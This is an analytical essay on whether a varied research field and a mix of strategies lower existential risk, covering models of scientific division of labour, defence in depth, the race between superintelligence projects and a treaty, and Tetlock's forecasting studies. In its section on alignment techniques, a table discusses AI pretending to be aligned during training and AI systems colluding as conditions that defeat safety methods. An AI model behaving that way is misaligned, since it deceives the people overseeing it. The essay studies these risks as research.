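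Alexander and colleagues distinguish between a field whose members work on different things and one whose members choose their work in different ways. To show that a field can have the first kind of diversity without the second, they designed a "swarm" of simulated scientists who all follow the same rule, which includes turning away from anyone who comes too close. A hundred of these typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, compared with 54 for a hundred mavericks. The comparison slightly favors the swarm, because its members occasionally had insight into where the nearest peak lay. Even so, a funder may not need to recruit mavericks if it can persuade ordinary researchers to avoid crowded topics.

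Johanna Thoma defended part of the original idea in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015). She pointed out that Weisberg and Muldoon's own results favoured a community made up only of mavericks. In her version of the model, nobody repeats earlier work. "Explorers" move as far as they can from what others have done, and "extractors" look for something new next to the best existing discovery. When scientists could see and move only one square at a time, communities of explorers made the fastest early progress. When they could see and move at least three squares, mixed communities did best.

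If this is right, adventurous members help a field only if others can understand their findings and change direction to follow them up. A specialist in food shocks may have an important idea about nuclear war, but it will not help much if nuclear strategists never read it. Thoma also found that at longer range extractors discovered more than four times as much per person as explorers. A funder who judged people by their individual output would therefore stop supporting the explorers, even though the community needs them.

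All these results depend on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues tested a landscape where the value of one approach doesn't help predict the value of similar ones. Copying other people's improvements made no difference to scientists' eventual success there. On a smoother landscape, copying cut the time they needed by about half or more. Nobody knows which kind of landscape existential risk resembles.

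### Does diversity trump ability?

A well-known but disputed theorem seems to avoid this dependence on simulations. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published what they described as a proof that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. Page later wrote that this was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected.

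Hong and Page's problem solvers are algorithms that search a fixed set of solutions for the best one. Each sometimes gets stuck on a solution that isn't the best, and one algorithm does better on average than the others. At every solution except the best, at least one algorithm will move on to a different one. Hong and Page take this to mean that some algorithm in the group can always find an improvement.

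Thompson shows that this does not follow. In her counterexample, solutions b and c are equally good and d is better. One algorithm moves from b to c, another moves from c back to b, and the best algorithm stays wherever it is. Some algorithm can always move, but a group that starts at b only alternates between b and c and never reaches d. The proof works if no two solutions are equally good.

Thompson uses a die to explain what is left of the theorem. Suppose each face stands for one of six algorithms. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50 results, you will almost certainly have 50 copies of the best algorithm, which get stuck exactly where a single copy would. The varied group wins only because it contains every algorithm, including the best one,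 while the "able" group is one algorithm repeated 50 times, and an employer choosing among real applicants never has to choose between two such groups.

The theorem assumes that whenever one framework gets stuck, another can make progress, but pluralists need to show that this is true for existential risk. For example, a historian, an ecologist and an engineer might all fail to work out how inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

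Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten algorithms chosen at random beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result but disagreed about the cause. When she made groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. Her finding is a good reason not to maximise diversity for its own sake. But the random group still beat the top scorers, at least on this artificial problem, which gives slight support to Futerman's idea of a lottery among good research proposals.

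### The danger of agreeing too soon

A field can also lose a good idea by sharing negative results too efficiently. Some doctors once suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no such bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause many ulcers.

This can happen even when a study is well run. Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one cures 55 per cent. If ten people are given the new treatment in a trial, there is a 26 per cent chance that it cures fewer than five. If every doctor hears the result and returns to the old treatment, nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If three hospitals each run their own trial without hearing the others' results, the chance that all three abandon the new treatment is less than 2 per cent.

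In simulations, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found that communities can be more reliable when their members know less about one another's results, though they also take longer to reach the right answer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), he showed that a community can keep exploring different options either by limiting information or by including people with extreme beliefs, who are hard to persuade. If it does both, its members keep disagreeing and never settle on the better option.

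*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined Zollman's models and found that limiting communication among researchers helps only on especially hard problems, where the options differ little and there is little evidence. Much existential risk research probably fits that description. But a funder could instead let everyone see a disappointing result and still pay one group to continue for a few more years, which would protect the idea without slowing learning across the field.

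### Members with different standards

In all the models so far, researchers agree on what counts as a good answer. Michelini and Osorio dropped that assumption in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025). In their main simulation, 30 scientists look for good approaches, and each approach consists of ten choices between two options. At every step a scientist changes one choice, keeps the change if it improves the approach by their own standards, and then considers adopting what others have found.

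Communities with different standards could outperform uniform ones, even when scientists disagreed about only around 30 per cent of the judgements behind a score. But this happened only if everyone communicated with everyone else and reported what they had tried and rejected as well as what they had adopted. An approach that is useless to the person who finds it may still help someone else. For example, a team working on hunger might reject a food as too expensive for ordinary markets, while people planning for a nuclear winter might want it because it can be made without sunlight.

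This is the opposite of Zollman's advice to limit information. When everyone has the same standards, news of a good result eventually reaches the whole community, and the main danger is that people agree too soon. But a discovery can be lost when standards differ, because the person who made it saw no reason to mention it. Michelini and Osorio point out that scientists get little credit for reporting failures, so a funder who wants this benefit may have to reward those reports.

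The result also depends on how Michelini and Osorio measure success. They average how satisfied each scientist is by that scientist's own standards. When they instead judged everyone by one randomly chosen scientist's standards, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and more diversity made them do worse. Uniform communities also did better for the first 30 to 40 of the 150 steps, regardless of which type did better in the end.

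Some questions about existential risk have one correct standard. People may reasonably disagree about whether a food reserve should mainly protect the poor or prevent extinction, but whether a crop grows under a darkened sky is a matter of fact. The simulation therefore supports having different goals within a field much more than having different standards of evidence.

### Incentives to explore

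Even if variety helps, researchers may have little reason to pursue it. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, first published in 2019, the philosopher Adrian Currie worries that science has become too conservative for the study of existential risk. He distinguishes "cold" searches, which explore ideas close to the ones people already favour, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ideas. The distinction draws on research into childhood. Adults usually solve problems more efficiently than young children, but children can do better when the solution requires unusual reasoning.

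Currie blames science's caution on several of its modern features, including competitive, peer-reviewed funding, very large projects, deepening divisions between disciplines and the pursuit of credit. He doesn't think cautious science is bad in general, but existential risks are mostly unprecedented and involve complicated, interacting systems, so researchers can't assume that the answer lies close to what they already know. He also notes that a community of cautious researchers can still explore widely if they form groups whose ideas are different enough.

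He presents the chapter as the start of a research programme rather than a set of policies, and his argument is mainly about science as a whole. Much of the money for existential risk research comes from private donors, who can fund a strange idea without an academic panel's approval. That removes one of the pressures he describes but may add another, because if most applicants depend on the same foundation, they have a reason to propose work that fits what they think it already believes.

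### Learning without feedback

Kitcher makes the important assumption that researchers can recognise a correct answer when they have one. Weisberg and Muldoon also make an important assumption, that the scientists in their model learn the true value of an approach as soon as they try it.

In the ten-researcher example, suppose both teams always produce an answer, governments can act on only one, and nobody can tell which is right. Under the six–four split, governments do best by following the team using A, which is right 59 per cent of the time. A single team of all ten researchers using A would be right slightly more often. The split is worthwhile only if governments choose correctly at least 72 per cent of the time when exactly one team is right.

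| How often governments choose correctly when one team is right | Chance of acting on a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48% |
| 72% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 74% |

Nobody can use the lessons of an existential catastrophe after it happens, and its absence teaches people very little. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent a century, and humanity survives the century, they should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 52 per cent. Two frameworks that disagree about the risk by a factor of ten could therefore coexist for many lifetimes without experience clearly favouring either.

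Smaller questions are easier to test. Engineers can measure whether a filter removes a virus from the air. Laboratories can add a harmless genetic marker to sewage and see which monitoring system detects it first. AI researchers can give a model a hidden flaw and see which safety tests reveal it. In such cases, several competing teams are likely to learn more than one team would, much as Kitcher's argument implies. Frameworks can also be tested in part, because a theory of how food shortages spread should have implications for ordinary droughts and export bans. But a theory that explains a regional shortage might not hold during a worldwide collapse.

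The other difficulty is time, and Kitcher's model of competing theories accounts for the losses from delay. Suppose the leading theory has a 55 per cent chance of being right and its rival 45 per cent, and that whichever is right has an even chance of overcoming its current problems if enough people work on it. Kitcher assumes that putting everyone on the wrong theory does as much harm as putting everyone on the right one does good. Dividing the researchers is then better than putting them all on the leading theory if an answer reached by dividing them is worth more than a fifth of what the community would gain by backing the right theory from the start. If the leading theory has a 75 per cent chance of being right, dividing them is never better.

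If a dangerous technology will arrive in five years, an answer that takes ten may be worth less than a fifth of an immediate one. People who expect advanced AI very soon therefore have a reason to accept less variety of frameworks than people who expect it in decades. But they should be fairly sure about the timing, because a field that drops the alternatives and then has twenty years after all will have lost most of the benefit of that time.

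### When disagreement should end

Variety meant to help people discover a fact should shrink as the evidence comes in, but it need not disappear. In the ten-researcher example, a single person on B provides more than half of the gain from the best split. If new evidence cut B's ceiling from 40 per cent to 5, that person would add only about one percentage point. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists still worked on phlogiston, so their mistake diverted very little effort from the rest of chemistry. A few geologists working on continental drift, who turned out to be right, diverted just as little from their own field.

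Experiments can't settle disagreements about values, such as whether preventing suffering matters more than ensuring that humanity survives, so a field that includes both views shouldn't expect one of them to win by any particular date. A single framework may involve disagreements about both values and facts. Researchers who study vulnerability may care especially about the people a famine would hit first, and evidence gives them no reason to stop. They may also believe that wars are much deadlier after a crop failure, a belief they should give up if good evidence contradicts it.

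Funders can treat these differently. They could support a factual idea for a fixed period and say beforehand what result would end or extend the grant. Giving each framework a permanent share of the budget would leave people with much less reason to abandon a factual claim that had failed. The conditions under which Zollman's communities never agree could also arise by accident. If every framework has its own funder, journals and conferences, its supporters will hear little from outsiders, and their jobs will depend on keeping their current beliefs.

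## Strategies that fail together or work against each other

A varied field may be safer even if its members learn nothing from one another, because one effort may succeed where another fails. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth, which AI developers are adopting, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). They combine safeguards during training, at release and afterwards so that a single failure does less harm. But extra safeguards add little protection if the same problem defeats all of them, and some efforts make others less likely to work.

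### Three layers of defence against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), point out that a disaster has to pass through three stages to cause extinction. It has to start, grow into a global catastrophe, and then kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. People can prevent it from starting, respond before it spreads worldwide, or make humanity resilient enough for some to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction is therefore

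p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the disaster starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance this century that terrorists release an engineered virus, a 10 per cent chance that the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance that the catastrophe causes extinction. The risk of extinction from such an attack is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent.

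| Change | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Halve any one of the three chances | 0.05% |
| Cut the chance of a release from 20% to 18% | 0.09% |
| Cut the chance of global spread from 10% to 8% | 0.08% |
| Cut the chance of extinction after global spread from 5% to 3% | 0.06% |

Halving any of the three chances halves the total risk, but cutting one by two percentage points reduces the total most if that chance is already the smallest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which chance their money could halve the most times. For large asteroids, they would spend little on the response stage and more on deflecting asteroids and securing food, because any catastrophe a large asteroid caused would almost certainly be global.

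"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" recommends funding all three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) when each has a decent chance of stopping a risk. This recommendation is based on diminishing returns, so it applies only to large budgets.

The formula still works when layers tend to fail together, if people use the right values for g and e. Suppose all three layers depend on whether the major powers cooperate, and there is an even chance that they do.

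| | Virus released | Spreads worldwide | Kills everyone | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The powers cooperate | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.0008% |
| The powers do not cooperate | 36% | 18% | 9% | 0.58% |
| Average of the two cases | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.29% |

Multiplying the three averages would still give 0.1 per cent, but the true risk is almost three times as high, because a release is much more likely when the powers are not cooperating. If one happens, the world is probably already in a poor position to respond, so the correct value of g is about 16 per cent instead of 10, and e is about 9 per cent instead of 5.

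Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worry about risk factors that weaken many defences at once, such as bad global governance. They illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra traffic to this one, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. In the virus example, halving the chance that the powers fail to cooperate would cut the risk to 0.15 per cent, about the same effect as halving the failure rate of one layer, and would probably reduce other risks too.

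*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises multiplying failure rates more generally. It studies industrial and technological disasters and finds that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and stop worrying. Accidents can also happen when every component works as designed. According to the paper, investigators at Chernobyl found no specific part that had failed, and the disaster came from interactions between parts. A protective layer can even cause the failure. The paper cites a faulty update to popular security software that crashed computers around the world, disrupting transport and financial markets.

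Kroll and colleagues dismiss speculation about existential risk from future AI, but their warning applies to any complicated system, including one built to prevent extinction. They want organisations to watch for the new coordination problems that backups create, though they don't oppose backups.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far the layers protecting people from advanced AI would fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

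Even a slight correlation between failures matters. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance.

Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged each combination by argument rather than by experiment, and they describe the results as exploratory.

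Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the second, another AI rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, called "weak-to-strong" training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

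The other four techniques are less similar. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for several AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

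| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
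| AI learns early in training to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes AI misbehave broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI generalises from safety training in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

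The three techniques that companies can adopt most easily share five of the seven conditions, so Dung and Mai think it is very risky to rely on them alone. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because the condition about AI capabilities combines two different problems. Dung and Mai explain that human feedback breaks down once AI is too capable for people to judge, even if it gets there gradually. The other two common techniques are at risk mainly if one generation of AI is suddenly far ahead of the last. If progress is steady, AI feedback might keep working after human feedback fails. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so sharing five unlikely conditions might be safer than sharing one likely one.

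The analysis of iterated amplification also contains a mistake. In the table, deception and collusion don't threaten it, but according to the accompanying text, both could happen. The conference version that Dung and Mai published in 2026 contains the same contradiction. This affects one of their conclusions, since they consider iterated amplification promising partly because so few conditions threaten it. If the text is right, four conditions threaten it, twice as many as for representation engineering.

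Their advice on choosing techniques doesn't depend on that detail. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails 10 per cent of the time and can add one more. One candidate also fails 10 per cent of the time, but it is similar to the first, so it fails in 80 per cent of the cases where the first does. The other fails 30 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons. Adding the similar technique means both fail 8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the different one, even though the different one fails three times as often on its own.

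However, developers may not be able to combine the techniques that differ most. The three common techniques and representation engineering all work with current training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that an AI gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas companies now teach most abilities before alignment. Scientist AI would need new designs and training methods. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case the usual ones stop working.

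Experiments with software support the worry about shared failures. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs written independently by different people for the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using 23 models, and also found many shared failures.

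Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Other research found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. These results count against any plan in which one AI checks another, though programming errors are not the same as deception.

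### Conditions that several plans share

The same problem affects whole plans. If three plans share no conditions, and each needs eight conditions that each have a 90 per cent chance of holding, at least one plan works about 82 per cent of the time. But the plans might have four of the eight conditions in common. For example, all three might need dangerous AI to arrive late enough, companies to recognise it, governments to act on warnings, and nobody to steal the most capable models.

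The four shared conditions have a 66 per cent chance of all holding (0.9⁴). If they do, each plan has a 66 per cent chance of meeting its other four conditions, and the chance that at least one plan does is 96 per cent. The overall chance that at least one plan meets all eight of its conditions is therefore 63 per cent (0.66 × 0.96).

| Conditions shared by all three plans | At least one of the three works | Limit with any number of such plans |
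|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 100% |
| 2 | 73% | 81% |
| 4 | 63% | 66% |
| 6 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 43% | 43% |

Three plans are still much better than one when they share half of their conditions, but a fourth would raise the chance of success by less than two percentage points. Raising the probability of one shared condition from 90 to 95 per cent would add about 3.5 points. A funder in that position should probably stop paying for new plans and work on the conditions that all the existing ones share.

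### Whether different bets need different worldviews

Some pluralists argue that funders need more than a variety of plans or techniques, because projects that seem different often come from people with the same outlook. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably fund monitoring and testing, whereas someone who thinks mainly about relationships might try to train AI to care for people. These pluralists add that some knowledge comes only from taking part in a process, so nobody can specify the results in a grant application. They conclude that bets are uncorrelated only if they differ in worldview, in what counts as a good answer and in ways of knowing.

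People who share a worldview can still make bets that fail for different reasons. In an online discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets*, a commenter who worked on climate at the grant-maker Founders Pledge said that its fund deliberately looked for projects that would matter most if others failed. For example, it supported both faster cuts in emissions and removing carbon from the air, which matters more if emissions stay high. The fund didn't need a new philosophy to see that these complement each other.

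People with very different outlooks can also depend on the same condition. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for an AI model, drawing on knowledge that comes from participation. But Anthropic then used AI feedback to train the model on those principles, so anything that makes AI feedback fail could make this model fail too.

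The argument is more convincing as a warning about where shared mistakes come from. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same errors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without going outside it. Five teams with different projects might overlook the same flaw if they all learned from the same people.

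Funders can look directly for beliefs their investments share. A critic in the climate discussion asked what belief all of the fund's investments seemed to share, and noticed that they aimed to reduce emissions and none helped people adapt to a hotter world. The Founders Pledge commenter agreed that adaptation could be another good bet if there were promising options. Asking about shared beliefs is more useful than asking whether applicants have different worldviews, because it helps funders identify a specific thing that could go wrong.

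Correlation also matters much more for some goals than for others. Another commenter objected that when projects help people directly, a movement should choose those with the highest expected value. That is right when the benefits add up. Two projects that each have a 10 per cent chance of saving a different 100 people will save 20 lives on average, whether or not their successes are correlated. But if either of two defences would be enough to prevent an extinction, correlation makes it more likely that both fail, so even a risk-neutral funder should prefer independent defences.

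### When one effort obstructs another

Efforts that share no weaknesses can still hinder each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who leave such interactions out of their formula, give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic. These slow the spread of the disease but may delay research on a life-saving treatment.

*No Place to Hide*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, found that no place is resilient against all of them. Isolation and self-sufficiency help in many disasters, but even Australia, which did well in the widest range of scenarios, needs trade and international cooperation. According to the study, many of the qualities that protect a place conflict with one another. A country that cuts its ties with the world to prepare for one disaster may be less able to cope with another.

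Protecting an AI project involves a similar trade-off. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments may need to centralise a project heavily to stop spies from stealing it. Centralising it would also make it easier for an enemy to destroy in a single attack. Their main argument concerns a larger conflict, between racing to build superintelligence and agreeing not to build it.

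People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what they imply.

The assumptions that make a race seem necessary also make it extremely dangerous. If China thought an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries, which could end American democracy.

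Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one government:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
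| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). A government should therefore hold back if p is more than one in nine. It needs little trust in the other side, because winning the race is worth much less than avoiding it.

The figures are only illustrative, and governments may see the payoffs differently. If winning alone were worth 9, a government would hold back only if it thought the other side more likely than not to do the same. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the government would race whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A president who expects superintelligence to be easy to control might well value victory that highly, however dangerous the race really was.

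Supporting both a treaty and a national project can be self-defeating when trust matters. Suppose a campaign for a treaty convinces Beijing that there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington will hold back, so China holds back too. If the United States also starts a national project as insurance in case the treaty fails, Beijing might lower its estimate to 30 per cent and begin racing. A donor who had supported both would then have paid for a project that undid the effect of the treaty campaign.

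The wish for insurance is understandable. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would build it.

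If inspections and satellite images could bring the 20 per cent below 10, the same government would do better to hold back, so verification doesn't have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman think it is feasible because very large data centres are hard to hide, though they accept that it would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Spending on verification is also less likely to frighten the other side than spending on racing, although inspectors might learn military secrets.

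### Campaigns that share a reputation

Political campaigns can damage one another within a single country. Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* describes two strategies that American AI safety advocates might try. They could ally with workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, which would mean criticising technology companies and probably moving to the left. Or they could prepare to advise security officials after a serious misuse of AI, which would mean staying nonpartisan. Those officials might consider an organisation unsuitable if it had just campaigned with the unions.

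Different organisations could pursue the two strategies, but Leicht thinks outsiders see the AI safety movement as a single group, so one member's failure hurts every member. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Some organisations campaigned hard for it, and Leicht thinks the backlash when the bill failed hurt most of the movement.

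Running more campaigns raises the chance that at least one causes a scandal. If ten organisations each run a risky political campaign with an independent 20 per cent chance of scandal, the chance of at least one scandal is 89 per cent. Every organisation faces that 89 per cent risk if the public blames the whole movement, but only its own 20 per cent risk if the public can tell the organisations apart.

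Leicht proposes that the movement become more varied, in ways outsiders can see. Some organisations would be openly Republican and others left-wing, and some would only do research while others only campaigned. They would sometimes criticise one another's bills in public, so that a group under attack could point to its record of disagreement. He insists that the differences must be real, because people seldom believe a pretence.

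Leicht draws on the climate movement, where protests by Extinction Rebellion have caused a backlash against some environmental organisations but not against those with a clearly different focus. This is plausible, though it rests on observation rather than careful study. Shared funding is a bigger obstacle to appearing independent, because opponents can dismiss any number of public disagreements between two groups if the same foundation pays for both. Leicht hopes that organisations with a clear party affiliation or a narrow subject would attract new donors, which would make their independence more credible.

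Visible differences among organisations protect their reputations, but they would do much less to resolve the conflict between racing to build a technology and seeking a moratorium on it. Beijing would respond to what the United States built, regardless of which American organisations had asked for it.

### When choosing one strategy is better

Mixing strategies is worse than choosing one if it weakens the best strategy by more than the others add. Suppose the United States would have a 40 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe if it pursued only a treaty, and a 30 per cent chance if it pursued only a race.

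| Chance that the treaty works while the race is under way | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 40% | 58% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 37% |

The mixture is much better if the race and the treaty don't affect each other, and still slightly better if the race halves the treaty's chances. If the race cuts those chances below about 14 per cent, the country would do better to pursue the treaty alone. Some interference therefore doesn't rule out a mixture. The choice requires an estimate of how severe the interference is, which for a race and a treaty depends mostly on what foreign leaders would think.

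Competition for people and money can have the same effect. A single plan that depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being met, has a 43 per cent chance of working. Splitting effort among three separate plans of this kind stops being worthwhile if it lowers each condition's chance to about 80 per cent, or to about 84 per cent if the plans share four conditions. If the three groups work together to keep the shared conditions at 90 per cent, the chance that at least one plan works is 52 per cent, even if the other conditions fall to 80 per cent.

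A government can sometimes keep two strategies from interfering with each other by trying one first and holding the other in reserve, but only if it can prepare the second without undermining the first. Preparing openly for a race could prevent a treaty from being signed, and preparing secretly could wreck the treaty if the other side found out. Storing food in case arms control fails doesn't create this problem, because neighbouring countries have little reason to feel threatened by it.

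## What the record shows about confident forecasts and commitment to one cause

Nobody has tested Chappell's claim about human fallibility by comparing donors who maximise with donors who divide their giving among causes in rough shares. But researchers have tested how accurate forecasters are, and some organisations have committed to one cause so publicly that others can check how well their assumptions held up.

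### Foxes and hedgehogs

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to put probabilities on political and economic events. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists eventually made some 28,000 predictions. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book on the study, experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election.

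Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration, meaning whether events they called 10 per cent likely happened about 10 per cent of the time, and on discrimination, meaning whether they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a formula that predicted more of the same. Experience, education and access to classified information made no significant difference.

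Style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock borrowed the term "hedgehog" for someone who explains as much as possible with one big idea, and "fox" for someone who combines many ideas and doubts all of them. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an online summary of the book, gives both groups' scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
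| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's recent past | 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.07 |

Hedgehogs did worse inside their own fields than outside them. They also changed their minds less when events surprised them, revising their beliefs by 19 per cent of the amount that their own earlier probabilities required, compared with about 59 per cent for foxes. If the evidence should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80 per cent to 50, a typical fox would have ended at about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog at 74.

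This is the best evidence that relying on one framework makes people's judgement worse, but it supports pluralism in one person's thinking more clearly than pluralism across a field. When Tetlock averaged the forecasts of all the hedgehogs, the result was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes, and more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs had different big ideas, so their most extreme mistakes partly cancelled out. A field of single-minded people may therefore judge quite well collectively if they are single-minded about different things and somebody combines their views.

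Open-mindedness can also go too far. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question, such as whether Canada would split up, into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, their accuracy was still down at the hedgehogs' level. People who plan for several AI futures might make the same mistake if they assign a probability to every vivid story.

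Experts of all kinds were overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events they considered 90 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. If a plan depended on eight independent conditions, each thought 90 per cent likely but actually 70 per cent likely, its chance of working would be 6 per cent (0.7⁸) instead of 43 per cent (0.9⁸). Overconfidence about elections may not carry over to AI plans, but anyone who multiplies such estimates should allow for it.

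### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of Tetlock's questions covered no more than five years. A smaller set, from 1988 and 1997, asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 or 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers after the last deadline had passed. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

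*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists in the 25-year nuclear forecasts, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. Given one country that had acquired nuclear weapons and one that had not, specialists would have rated the first as likelier to do so about 97 per cent of the time. Ord's critics therefore went too far in saying there was no evidence of useful forecasting beyond about five years.

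The result doesn't extend easily to existential risk. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes, and they point out that Pakistan was obviously a greater proliferation risk than Ireland. They also had few forecasters, who worked in a hurry. For a catastrophe that has never happened, forecasters have no past cases to learn from.

### The 2022 tournament

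Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why ordinary forecasting contests work poorly for existential risk. Forecasters improve through quick feedback, but the outcomes that matter may be decades away, and it is hard to know which earlier events would give warning of them. They suggest also scoring people on how well they predict the judgements of other good forecasters, which can be checked within days. On short-run questions, people who do this well also tend to predict events accurately, but nobody knows whether that holds over a century.

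The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on short-run questions, and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers paid people for persuading others.

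Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks* gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

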